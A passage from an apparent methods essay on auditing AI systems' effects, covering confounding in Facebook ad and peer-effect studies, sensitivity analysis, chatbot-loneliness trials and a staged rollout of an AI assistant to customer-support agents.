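The medians understate the typical error because some estimates were too high and others too low. Where experiments found a lift of about 4% in final steps, the middle half of the double machine learning estimates ran from −62% to +41%. Adjustment brought the estimate closer to the experimental one in about four out of five cases. In the rest, the auditor would have done better with the unadjusted comparison.

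Small absolute errors produce these large relative ones. Suppose 42 in 10,000 people who see an ad buy the product, and 40 of them would have bought it anyway. The lift is 5%. If the adjusted comparison gives 34 instead of 40, the estimated lift is 24%. An audit of a rare outcome, such as a serious complaint, would be just as sensitive to small absolute errors.

### How the platform's choices caused the error

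People can see an ad only if they visit Facebook during the campaign, and those who visit often tend to do more elsewhere online, including shopping. Each visit triggers auctions for the available slots. Facebook ranks the competing ads by the advertiser's bid, the predicted probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, and the ad's quality. It therefore tends to show an ad to people who were already likely to buy, and it keeps updating its predictions during the campaign.

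The researchers had only snapshots of this process. They recorded most features on the Sunday before the experiment and recorded Facebook's prediction when an auction first considered the person. Someone who started looking for running shoes two weeks later might see many more shoe ads and also buy shoes, but the covariates would not reflect the change. Chance also affects exposure, for instance when an advertiser uses up its daily budget or a user stops scrolling just before the ad, so overlap was probably not the main obstacle.

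Gordon and colleagues believe that the error is "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'". Correcting it would require the inputs to every auction, which platforms typically don't keep because the storage and engineering would cost too much. They cite a study by Tunuguntla that had these records from a purpose-built bidding system and came close to the experimental result. But they could not add auction records to their own data to test this explanation. They also tuned their neural networks on a sample of the experiments and used the same settings for all of them. Since better-tuned models gave better estimates in the Windows data, poor tuning may account for part of the error.

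The relative error was smaller in campaigns aimed at new customers than at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. It was also smaller when few people would have acted without the ad, and when a smaller share of the test group saw it, leaving more people for comparison. Even in these campaigns, the average error remained high.

### Peer effects and past behaviour

An earlier study on the same platform had a much more encouraging result. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) measured how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. (Both had financial interests in Facebook.) For a small random percentage of user-link pairs, Facebook withheld the friend's post from the user's News Feed. People shared the link 0.130% of the time when they saw the post and 0.019% of the time when Facebook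 withheld it, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with 677 million observations of people who had not been exposed to the link in their normal use of Facebook. Friends tend to have similar interests, so these people were less likely to share the link anyway, and the unadjusted comparison gave a ratio of 28.5. They fitted a separate propensity score for each website, with several sets of covariates. The last two columns below use their estimates to express the remaining error in two ways.

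| Covariates | Estimated ratio | Bias removed from the ratio | Bias removed from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | | |
| Age and gender | 22 | 28% | 8% |
| Those plus general activity on Facebook | 20.0 | 39% | 13% |
| Those plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 78% | 46% |
| Age, gender, activity and past sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 91% | 71% |
| All of these | 7.4 | 97% | 88% |
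| Experiment | 6.8 | | |

One well-chosen covariate, how often the person had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, removed more bias than thousands of others. With all the covariates included, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one. The headline figure of 97% of bias removed applies to the effect measured as a ratio. A subgroup effect curve measures differences, and on that scale the full set of covariates removed 88% of the bias.

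The remaining bias was concentrated in the fifth of websites that had been least popular before the study, where every set of covariates left a similar, substantial amount. Hardly anyone had shared links from these sites, so past sharing did little to predict who would share them during the study. An auditor of a new AI product may face the same difficulty if the outcome is something people could not do before the product existed.

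### What separates the two results

Part of the contrast comes from the size of the effects. Most of the sharing after a friend's post would not have happened without the post, so an analyst who attributed all of it to the post would overstate the effect by only 17%. For an ad whose true lift is 5%, the same mistake would produce an estimate 21 times the true effect.

The two adjustments differed less in accuracy than the headline results suggest. The full model for peer effects still underestimated the rate of sharing without the post by about 9%, an error that would turn an ad's lift of 5% into 15%. The median estimate for final steps, a lift of 24%, corresponds to a rate about 15% too low. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that even the better method would have failed to measure the effects of ads accurately.

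The covariates in the study of peer effects also better captured what determined exposure. Exposure there depended largely on shared interests, which a six-month record of what someone had shared captures well. The ad system targeted people who were about to act. Gordon and colleagues had at most a month of past purchases, which reveals less about who is about to act, and someone who has just bought a sofa may not want another. Neither study varied these features separately, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

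### Who decides that someone uses the system

For an AI product, the most useful covariates therefore depend on who decides whether a user is exposed. If users decide for themselves, the auditor needs data on their past behaviour related to the outcome being measured, although these data miss sudden changes such as a rush of work.

If an employer decides who gets access, the auditor can ask for the rule. If the rule used only role and seniority, Z needs only those two variables, although a rule without exceptions leaves no overlap in Z between employees with and without access. Access is harder to model when managers hand out licences at their discretion, because they may favour promising staff for unrecorded reasons.

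If an algorithm decides who is offered the AI system, the direction of the bias depends on what the algorithm predicts. If a bank's app offered an AI helper to customers who seemed stuck, they would look worse off than other customers even if the helper did them good. Each time the algorithm makes a decision, the operator should record its inputs, its score and whether the offer appeared. The auditor can then compare people for whom the algorithm had the same decision to make, instead of comparing frequent visitors with infrequent ones. Gordon and colleagues suggest two easier methods, using accidental randomness in the existing system and adding some deliberately. An operator that overrode its algorithm at random in a small share of cases would give the auditor an experiment without changing the product for most people.

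### Widening the band for hidden confounding

Often none of this is available, and the auditor has to ask how wrong the results would be if a relevant trait were missing from Z. Sensitivity analysis answers that question for a stated strength of the missing trait. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, start from the fact that a missing trait causes two errors, one in the outcome models and one in the weights derived from the propensity score. The bias is the covariance of these errors. It can therefore be no larger than

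B = |ρ| · C_Y · C_D · S

where

- S = σ · √(E[1/(π(Z)(1 − π(Z)))]), and σ is the standard deviation of outcomes around the outcome models' predictions. The auditor can estimate S from the data.
- C_Y² is the share of that remaining variation in the outcome that the hidden trait would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which the average of 1/(π(1 − π)) would rise if the propensity score included the trait.
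- ρ is the correlation between the two errors. Setting it to 1 gives the worst case.

The auditor has to choose C_Y, C_D and ρ, because the data contain no information about a trait that nobody recorded.

The formula applies to one group as well as to the whole workforce, if the auditor calculates every term within the group. Applied at each x, it gives a wider band:

ĝ(x) − c · SE(x) − B(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ ĝ(x) + c · SE(x) + B(x)

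The original band has a 95% probability of containing, at every x simultaneously, the curve that the doubly robust estimate converges to. If the true curve is always within B(x) of that curve, the wider band contains the true curve with at least the same probability. This argument ignores the error in estimating S, which is usually minor. Chernozhukov and colleagues give limits for one group at a time, without the larger critical value needed for a uniform band. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) formally derives uniform bands of this kind for effects that vary over time instead of between groups.

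Suppose the audit of the writing assistant reports effects for five groups by years of service, and the assistant seems to reduce the longest-serving group's output by an average of 0.8 documents a month. The group has 2,000 employees, half of them use the assistant at every value of the recorded covariates, and σ is 4 documents. Then S is 4 × √4 = 8, and the standard error is 8/√2,000 = 0.18. For five independent groups, a 95% guarantee needs a critical value of 2.57, which gives a margin of 0.46. The table shows what happens when a hidden trait has equal C_Y² and C_D² and ρ takes its worst-case value.

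| C_Y² and C_D² | Largest bias, B | Estimate after removing up to B | Widened band | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.26 to −0.34 | Harm |
| 2% | 0.16 | −0.96 to −0.64 | −1.42 to −0.18 | Harm |
| 5% | 0.40 | −1.20 to −0.40 | −1.66 to 0.06 | Undecided |
| 10% | 0.80 | −1.60 to 0 | −2.06 to 0.46 | Undecided |

The finding of harm disappears once both values exceed about 4.3%. A strength of 5% would arise, for example, if half of the group had unusually difficult assignments that the records don't show and that reduce output by 1.8 documents a month, and if 61% of that half used the assistant, against 39% of the other half. The bias would then be −0.40, the value in the table. An auditor who knows the company could say whether an imbalance that large is likely.

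Increasing the group to 20,000 employees would let the finding hold up to a strength of about 8%. No sample size could make it hold beyond 10%, because at that strength the bias alone could account for the whole estimate.

Differences between groups are even less reliable, because the bias can be positive in one group and negative in another. At a strength of 5%, the gap between two such groups could be wrong by 0.8 documents. In the earlier example of ambitious employees, the hidden trait had a C_Y² of 19% and a C_D² of 33%. With these values, the formula gives the example's bias of 2 documents in each group.

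### Choosing a plausible strength

Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend that every study report the minimum strength a hidden trait would need to overturn its conclusion. Their example is 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts offered by some American employers. After adjustment for income, age and other covariates, eligibility for a plan raised people's net financial assets by about $7,900. But firms that offer these plans may differ in other ways, and many add their own contributions. From the usual size of those contributions, they derived a C_Y² of about 4% and a C_D² of about 3%, which would allow a bias of up to $4,500. A hidden trait this strong could overturn the conclusion about one group without overturning the conclusion about everyone. The confidence limits for the average effect stayed above zero, but the lower limit for people in the second-lowest quarter of incomes fell just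 below zero.

An auditor can also leave out a covariate that they do have, measure its strength, and argue that no hidden trait is likely to be stronger. In the 401(k) data, a hidden trait as strong as income could have overturned the result, but one a quarter as strong could not. The strength of this argument depends on the covariates used for comparison. In the peer-effects data, a researcher with only age and gender would have judged hidden traits against two weak covariates, even though the missing record of past sharing mattered far more.

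An estimate can tolerate a lot of confounding and still be inaccurate, as the Windows feature illustrates. With ρ set to 0.5, Young and colleagues found that a hidden trait with a strength of only 1.31% would have reduced the accurate estimate, for general performance, to zero. Reducing the biased estimate, for the targeted outcome, to zero would have taken a strength of 74.8%, because the feature's effect on that outcome was so large. An auditor who wants to know whether the effect exceeds some threshold should test against that threshold instead of zero.

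Other methods assume that a hidden trait changes any person's odds of using the system by a factor of at most Λ. *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors* (Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) and *B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) use such a limit to bound the effect for each kind of person. When Λ is 1, the B-Learner score becomes the ordinary doubly robust score. Difficult assignments in the example above correspond to a Λ of 1.56. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, that limit alone allows a bias of 1.4 documents instead of 0.4, because it does not restrict how strongly the trait affects output. Chernozhukov and colleagues object that a limit for every person is also a stronger assumption than an auditor needs, since the bias depends on averages.

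An auditor who tries many strengths of unmeasured confounding and then reports one is selecting a result, just as when searching through subgroups. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) addresses this with bands that hold for a range of strengths at once.

### Outcomes the system cannot have affected

The data do contain some evidence about hidden traits. A placebo test can use output from before the launch or other outcomes that the system cannot have changed. Eckles and Bakshy mention a study by Cohen-Cole and Fletcher of supposed peer effects on acne, headaches and height. A friend's height does not change one's own, so a method that finds such an effect is probably picking up something else that friends share.

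A good placebo outcome has the same hidden causes as the real one. An advertiser could check whether people who saw its ad also bought more from unrelated shops, which would suggest that they were more active online. For the writing assistant, the auditor could count the meetings that colleagues had put in each employee's calendar before the launch. If users had fewer meetings than comparable non-users, they probably also had more time to write. An outcome unrelated to workload, such as eye colour, would not reveal this difference.

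The placebo estimates need the same covariates and the same kind of band as the estimates for the real outcome. A band from −1 to 1 document contains zero, but it is also consistent with a bias larger than the apparent harm of 0.8.

A placebo effect can also suggest how much confounding to assume in the sensitivity analysis. If the estimated placebo effect is 0.3 and S for the placebo outcome is 8, then |ρ| · C_Y · C_D is about 0.04. If we assume the hidden trait affects both outcomes about equally, multiplying 0.04 by S for the real outcome gives a value for B.

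An estimate can be wrong even if it stops changing as auditors add covariates step by step, though they often find that stability reassuring. In the peer-effects study, the estimate for the least popular websites barely changed whichever covariates the researchers used, and it was wrong every time. The estimate for popular websites changed a lot when the researchers added past sharing, which correctly indicated that the shorter lists of covariates had been inadequate.

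## A four-week trial of chatbot use and loneliness

Random assignment removes hidden confounding only from the comparison that researchers randomise. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT and let them decide how long to talk to it. Their most consistent finding concerns the time people spent, which they did not randomise.

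### Nine conditions and no control group

OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), states that the team recruited 2,539 people online, of whom 981 finished. Participants were given a ChatGPT account, told to use it for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and paid $100 if they completed the study.

The team randomly assigned each participant a mode and a type of daily task. The mode was text, a voice with a distant and professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging one. For the task, some people got personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got practical ones, such as learning to budget, and the rest chose their own topics. About 109 people finished the trial in each of the nine combinations. People in the voice modes could also type, which blurs the contrast with text.

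The four main outcomes were loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it. Each was an average of questionnaire answers. The loneliness score averaged answers to eight questions, each on a scale from 1 to 4.

Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can show whether voice is better or worse than text, but not whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier. On average, participants who finished the trial were less lonely after four weeks and socialised less. Either change could have come from the chatbot, the season, or answering questionnaires for a month. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* quotes Fang as saying that future studies could benefit from a control group without AI.

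### What the team randomised and what users chose

The companion report describes several effects of mode and task. Voice users were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than text users. People given personal prompts were lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. A later version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of any condition.

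One weakness of the earlier results is that their standard errors may be too small. A regression table in the first version has 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, although only 981 people finished the trial. This matches a regression with five rows per person (4,905 rows) and nine coefficients. Treating five rows from one person as five people can make standard errors too small by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. Consistent with this, one standard error is 0.014 in the table but 0.03 in a figure.

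The other weakness of the earlier analysis is that it controlled for how long people used the chatbot, which the mode can influence. Among the top tenth of participants by ChatGPT use, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set task. Suppose the mode has no effect on loneliness, and each mode has 200 people, of whom 100 are lonely and score 3 and the other 100 score 2. The lonely people talk for a long time in either mode, and the engaging voice leads half of the others to do the same.

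| | Text | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people who talk for long | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Other people who talk for long | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Average loneliness, everyone | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Average loneliness, long users | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| Average loneliness, short users | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Among participants who used the chatbot for long periods, its voice seems to reduce loneliness by a third of a point. The randomised comparison of all participants correctly shows no difference.

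The trial did not randomise how long people used the chatbot. People who used it longer ended the month lonelier and socialised less, and the heaviest users also became more dependent on it. Long use may cause these changes, but people also talk to a chatbot more when they have had a bad month. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would help account for people who were already lonely, but not for someone whose relationship ended in week two. A trial that randomly assigned daily time limits could test whether longer use causes the changes.

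The claims about particular kinds of user rest on a mixture of the two.

| Finding | Comparison | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The heaviest users socialised less and became more dependent | Heavy and light users | Users' own choice of time |
| Long use of the neutral voice went with less socialising than long use of text | Modes, given the time spent | Random mode, self-chosen time |
| People with high early dependence improved more with the engaging voice than with text | Modes within a group | Random mode, but a group defined after a week of use |
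| People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it, were more dependent | People with different attitudes | No random assignment |

Only the third finding resembles a subgroup effect curve, because it compares two randomised conditions among similar people. Its weakness is that the team first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, when the voice could already have influenced them. A subgroup variable has to predate the assignment. Loneliness and socialising at the start do, so an auditor could safely plot the effect of voice against starting loneliness.

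The last finding is that trust predicts dependence. This could be true even if trust doesn't change the effect of any mode, because trusting people may become dependent in every mode. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has a similar problem. It assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or to word games for three weeks and found no significant overall effect on their social lives. It then linked a stronger desire for connection to seeing the chatbot as more human, and linked seeing it as more human to a larger reported impact on relationships, but it didn't randomise how human the chatbot seemed.

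### What doubly robust scores add when assignment is random

In a randomised trial, the auditor knows the propensity scores. Every participant here had a one-third chance of being assigned to each mode, so overlap is perfect and the propensity model can't be wrong. The doubly robust estimate is therefore consistent even when the outcome models are poor, provided everyone stays to the end.

Good outcome models still reduce the noise, because the score removes the part of the outcome that they predict. Someone's loneliness today, for example, strongly predicts their loneliness in four weeks. If the models predict half of the variation in the outcome, the standard error falls by 29%, as it would if the trial had twice as many people.

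The scores matter most when people drop out. Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start, but 61% of the recruits did not finish. Suppose again that the mode has no effect and that half of the recruits in each mode score 3 for loneliness and half score 2. With text, 20% of those who score 3 and 60% of those who score 2 finish. With the engaging voice, 40% of both finish. The average among finishers is then 2.25 with text and 2.5 with voice, so the voice appears to make people lonelier. This bias arises even though the overall completion rate is 40% in both modes.

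To correct for this, let V be 1 for people assigned to voice, T be 1 for people assigned to text, and R be 1 for those who finish. Write q1(Z) and q0(Z) for the probability that someone with covariates Z finishes in each mode. The score becomes

ψ = μ1(Z) − μ0(Z) + V · R · (Y − μ1(Z)) / (⅓ · q1(Z)) − T · R · (Y − μ0(Z)) / (⅓ · q0(Z))

Every recruit gets a score, including the dropouts, whose corrections are zero. In the example, a lonely person who finishes with text has a weight of 3/0.2 = 15 and a less lonely one has a weight of 3/0.6 = 5. These weights restore the original balance. The estimate is consistent if either the outcome models or the completion probabilities are right.

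The correction assumes that among people with the same Z and the same mode, leaving is unrelated to the outcome. This assumption fails if people leave because the chatbot has made them feel worse. The trial's weekly questionnaires could help, since a model can use the last answers people gave before leaving, but the questionnaires don't record what happened afterwards.

### How much harm the trial could have missed

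Subgroup questions need far more people than questions about averages. Suppose n people split evenly between two conditions, and outcomes have a standard deviation of s. The average effect has a standard error of 2s/√n. In half of the sample it is 2s/√(n/2), and the difference between the effects in two such halves has a standard error of

√2 · 2s/√(n/2) = 4s/√n

The standard error of the difference in effect between halves is twice that of the average effect. A trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the average effect, and sixteen times as many to detect a difference half that size. If 1,000 people are enough to detect the average effect, the trial needs 4,000 for the larger difference and 16,000 for the smaller one.

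Effects on small groups are even harder to estimate. For a group with 5% of the users, the standard error is √20 (about 4.5) times the overall one, and a uniform band widens the margin of error further.

The next table applies this to the comparison of the engaging voice with text, where each arm had about 327 finishers. Effects are in standard deviations of the outcome. The last column gives the effect that the trial would detect 80% of the time without adjusting for covariates. For a single comparison, that effect is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84). For a band over twenty groups, each with 5% of the participants, the critical value is 3.02, so the detectable effect rises to 3.86 standard errors.

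| Question | People per mode | Standard error | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone | 327 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Difference between two halves | 164 in each half | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Effect on one group of 5%, chosen in advance | 16 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Effect on the same group, in a band over twenty groups | 16 | 0.35 | 1.35 |

If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, 1.35 standard deviations is a full point. Everyone in the vulnerable group would have to move by a whole step on all eight questions, for instance from "rarely" to "sometimes", before the band reliably showed the change. Covariates that predict half of the variation would lower the threshold to 0.95 standard deviations, which is still a very large effect. The overall average would not reveal the harm either, because a harm of one standard deviation to 5% of users moves it by only 0.05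 standard deviations.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, which requires about 70% more people than the usual 0.05 for the same power. It also singles out differences between groups as something trials need enough power to study.

### Showing that a harm is small

With 16 people per mode, the band would include zero for almost any chatbot, so it is no evidence of safety.

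To argue for safety, the auditor has to choose an equivalence margin before seeing the results. The margin is the largest harm small enough to ignore. The auditor can claim that any harm is smaller than the margin only if the confidence limit for harm is below it. Suppose the margin is an increase in loneliness of 0.2 standard deviations, and the estimated effect of the engaging voice is exactly zero. The one-sided 95% limit is 1.645 standard errors above the estimate. This limit is 0.13 for all participants, so the auditor can rule out a harm of 0.2, but it is 0.58 for a group of 5% of participants, which is too high to rule out that harm.

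If the true effect is zero, a group that makes up 5% of participants needs about 309 people per mode to have an 80% chance of passing this test. The whole trial would then need about 18,500 finishers and, at the same dropout rate, 48,000 recruits. Recruiting more of the vulnerable people would be cheaper. Speaking to AI Frontiers, Fang suggested a similar approach, in which a follow-up would screen for people who already have severe loneliness or depression.

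The auditor can claim that every group is safe without a uniform band, provided each group's own 95% limit is below the margin. If the claim is false, at least one group suffers a harm above the margin, and that group's limit will fall below the margin at most 5% of the time. The auditor does need a simultaneous guarantee to report a list of the groups that passed, because each entry is a separate claim that could be wrong.

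The margin is a judgement about how much loneliness matters. A company that sets the margin after seeing the results can almost always choose one that its product meets.

### Newer trials with people who did not use a chatbot

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, report a much larger French trial, this one with a control group. They asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group rated such conversations as more pleasant than the control group did. An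 audit that measured only users' enjoyment would therefore have missed the harm.

If all 12,365 people answered the final survey, the trial could detect an average effect as small as about 0.05 standard deviations, a difference of 0.10 between the effects in two halves of the sample, and an effect of 0.23 in a subgroup containing 5% of participants. The subgroup figure is about a quarter of the corresponding figure for the MIT trial.

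In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik said they would compare effects by starting loneliness, remote work, gender, age and relationship status. Choosing these characteristics in advance protects them from the suspicion that they picked groups after seeing the results. The plan corrects for the number of outcomes within each of three families, but not for the number of groups.

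It also accounts for unequal dropout with a method named after the economist David Lee, who is not the Lee of the band's Lee, Okui and Whang. If 80% of the control group and 76% of the chatbot group answer the final survey, the analyst estimates the effect twice, once without the loneliest 5% of the control group's answers and once without the least lonely 5%. The two estimates are bounds on the effect among people who would answer in either condition, as long as assignment to the chatbot can only discourage people from answering.

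The trial estimates the effect of being asked to talk to a chatbot, whether or not people did so, so differences between groups may reflect differences in compliance. If talking to the chatbot raises loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations in both young and old people, but 80% of the young and 40% of the old comply, the estimated effects are 0.16 and 0.08. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of thinking about one's feelings every day for a month. Fréget told Fortune that an AI conversation may in some cases prolong rumination, but a diary might do that too.

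UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial, in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. With about 99 students in each group, the margin of error for the comparison between chatbot and journal is roughly 0.28 standard deviations before adjustment, so the chatbot could have been moderately better or worse. The researchers caution that the study does not show that chatbots are harmful, and suggest that more isolated people, such as the elderly, might benefit from them.

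*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, which may have helped them. It also cites evidence more favourable to chatbots, including experiments in which a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than journaling did, and a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion did better than those without one.

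These results may be compatible, because the trials used different chatbots, comparisons and people. A wellness app may well help students while open-ended personal conversations harm the average French adult. Comparing the trials does not show which French adults were harmed.

### Opposite effects within one group

Some critics doubt that group averages can answer that question. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that audits wrongly treat members of a demographic group as experiencing harm in the same way. Two people in one group can read the same reply differently, and it may hurt only one of them. A chatbot that adapts to its users also behaves differently with each one. Dividing people into finer groups doesn't solve this, because the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

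Even in a randomised trial, an average effect can hide opposite effects on different people. If a chatbot causes loneliness in 30% of a group and prevents it in another 30%, its average effect is zero, and the trial would give the same results if the chatbot had affected nobody.

The data do limit how many people can have been harmed. Let p1 be the share of people who would be lonely with the chatbot and p0 the share who would be lonely without it. A trial with a control group estimates both. The share harmed, meaning those who would be lonely only with the chatbot, satisfies

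max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

The lower bound holds because the number of lonely people can't rise by more than the number the chatbot makes lonely. The upper bound holds because everyone harmed is lonely with the chatbot and would not be lonely without it.

Suppose that the rate of loneliness among 200 people is 30% in either case. The share harmed could be anything from 0 to 30%. Now suppose that half of the 200 tend to brood, and that the trial recorded this at the start.

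| | Lonely without the chatbot | Lonely with it | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who brood | 40 | 55 | 15 to 55 |
| 100 others | 20 | 5 | 0 to 5 |
| All 200, ignoring brooding | 60 | 60 | 0 to 60 |
| All 200, using brooding | 60 | 60 | 15 to 60 |

Grouping users by one well-chosen characteristic shows that the chatbot harmed at least 7.5% of them, although its average effect was zero. When loneliness is a yes-or-no outcome, this lower bound is the average of max(g(x), 0) over all users, where g(x) is the subgroup effect curve.

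Inserting the estimated curve into the formula would exaggerate the harm, because chance makes some unharmed groups look harmed and the formula ignores errors in the other direction. The lower limit of the uniform band is below the true curve at every x with at least 95% probability, so averaging that limit over all users, with negative values set to zero, gives a safe lower bound on the share harmed. If the lower limit is 5 percentage points for the half of users who brood and negative for the others, the auditor can report that the chatbot harmed at least 2.5% of users.

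The bounds address only part of Cha's objection, because they cover only people whose answers to a fixed question got worse. Cha is also concerned with harms that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire and with users whose view of the same behaviour changes over time, such as someone who first enjoys a chatbot's culturally specific food recommendations and later finds them reductive. An auditor could let participants describe harms in their own words during the trial and count the reports in both groups. This comparison works only between two versions of the system, because a control group without a chatbot has no conversations to report on.

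## An AI assistant introduced in stages in customer support

Employers rarely randomise who gets a new tool and more often introduce it in stages, because training sessions and licences are limited. The people still waiting can then serve as a comparison group. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) used a staged rollout to study 5,172 customer-support agents. They found that an AI assistant helped the least skilled agents most, which is probably the best-known claim about who gains from AI at work.

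### The rollout and the average effect

The agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat for a large firm that sells software to small American businesses. A software company had built the assistant on OpenAI's GPT-3 and trained it with extra weight on chats by the best agents. The assistant suggested replies and links to documentation, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

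Each agent needed a three-hour training session. Only two people ran these sessions, so the rollout took several months, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Managers chose when each agent was trained, and they tended to stagger training within teams to avoid disrupting the service. In an average team, 5% of agents had access in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. During the study, 1,636 agents worked with the assistant.

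The main outcome was the number of customer problems an agent resolved per hour, calculated monthly. Agents who later got the assistant had resolved 2.0 an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it, so managers seem to have favoured stronger agents. To remove this difference, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted the regression

Y_it = α_i + δ_t + γ(tenure_it) + β · D_it + error

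Here α_i is the usual level of agent i, δ_t is whatever changed for all agents in month t, and γ is the normal improvement with months of tenure. D_it is 1 once the agent has the assistant. The estimate of β was 0.30 problems an hour, with a standard error of 0.03, which is 15% of the earlier average. (The 2023 working paper had put the gain at nearly 14%.)

This regression assumes that the effect is the same for everyone and never changes. If the effect does change, the regression is misleading because it partly compares new adopters with agents who already have the assistant, so growth in the early adopters' gains reduces the estimate for later ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried four newer estimators that avoid this comparison. The estimates range from 0.22 to 0.58, or from 11% to 29%, though they describe the results as similar. All are clearly positive, but the size of the average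 effect is less certain than it appears from the headline figure.

### Effects by skill and tenure

To measure skill, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents on speed, the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction. They averaged the ranks over the three months before an agent got the assistant and divided the agents into fifths. Skill therefore predates adoption, as a subgroup variable should. (The same study also groups agents by how closely they followed the suggestions in their first month with the assistant, which does not.)

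The table gives the effects on problems resolved per hour. The published intervals are pointwise. The last column uses a critical value of 2.58, which is large enough for a uniform band over five groups, however their errors are correlated.

| Group when the assistant arrived | Effect | 95% pointwise interval | 95% intervals for all five groups at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by skill | 0.53 | 0.43 to 0.62 | 0.40 to 0.65 |
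| Second fifth | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.39 | 0.19 to 0.41 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.37 | 0.12 to 0.40 |
| Highest fifth by skill | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.14 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
| Under one month of tenure | 0.71 | 0.58 to 0.84 | 0.53 to 0.88 |
| 1–2 months | 0.39 | 0.31 to 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| 3–6 months | 0.36 | 0.23 to 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.53 |
| 7–12 months | 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.48 |
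| Over 12 months | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.14 | −0.12 to 0.18 |

Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern, because even with the wider intervals, the least skilled fifth gained more than the average of 0.30 and the most skilled fifth gained less. The middle three groups are indistinguishable from the average and from one another, so the evidence that gains vary with skill comes almost entirely from the least and most skilled groups.

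The standard errors treat agents as independent. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for influences shared by agents in the same location, the standard error of the average effect rose by about half. If the standard errors for the fifths rose as much, the lower limit for the least skilled would be 0.34 and the upper limit for the most skilled would be 0.27. Both intervals would still exclude the average effect, but only narrowly.

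The evidence of harm is weaker. Among the most skilled agents, the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly, and both declines were statistically significant with pointwise intervals. But the study reports five outcomes for each of five skill groups and five tenure groups, or 50 estimates in total. Intervals that cover all 50 effects at once would need a critical value of 3.29, and small declines are the findings least likely to remain significant at that threshold.

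### Would the weakest agents have recovered anyway?

Agents can be in the lowest fifth because they are less skilled or because they had an unlucky three months. The unlucky ones will tend to do better afterwards, with or without an assistant, and lucky agents in the highest fifth will tend to do worse. This is regression to the mean, and it produces the pattern in the table.

The regression for the five groups doesn't remove this problem. Agents who never got the assistant have no skill group, because the study measures skill at adoption. The regression therefore compares each group with a trend shared by all agents, instead of with agents who had the same scores but were still waiting for the assistant. However, it compares each agent's later output with their output in all earlier months, not only the three that determined their group, which reduces the problem for agents with a long record.

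Regression to the mean probably explains some, but not all, of the least skilled fifth's larger gain. They gained 0.53 problems an hour, or 36%, which implies that they had resolved about 1.46 an hour beforehand, 0.51 fewer than average. If a fifth of that shortfall was temporary, they would have gained 0.1 without the assistant. By a rough calculation, about 44% of the shortfall would have to be temporary to explain the whole difference between their gain and the average of 0.30. That seems high for a score based on roughly 440 chats.

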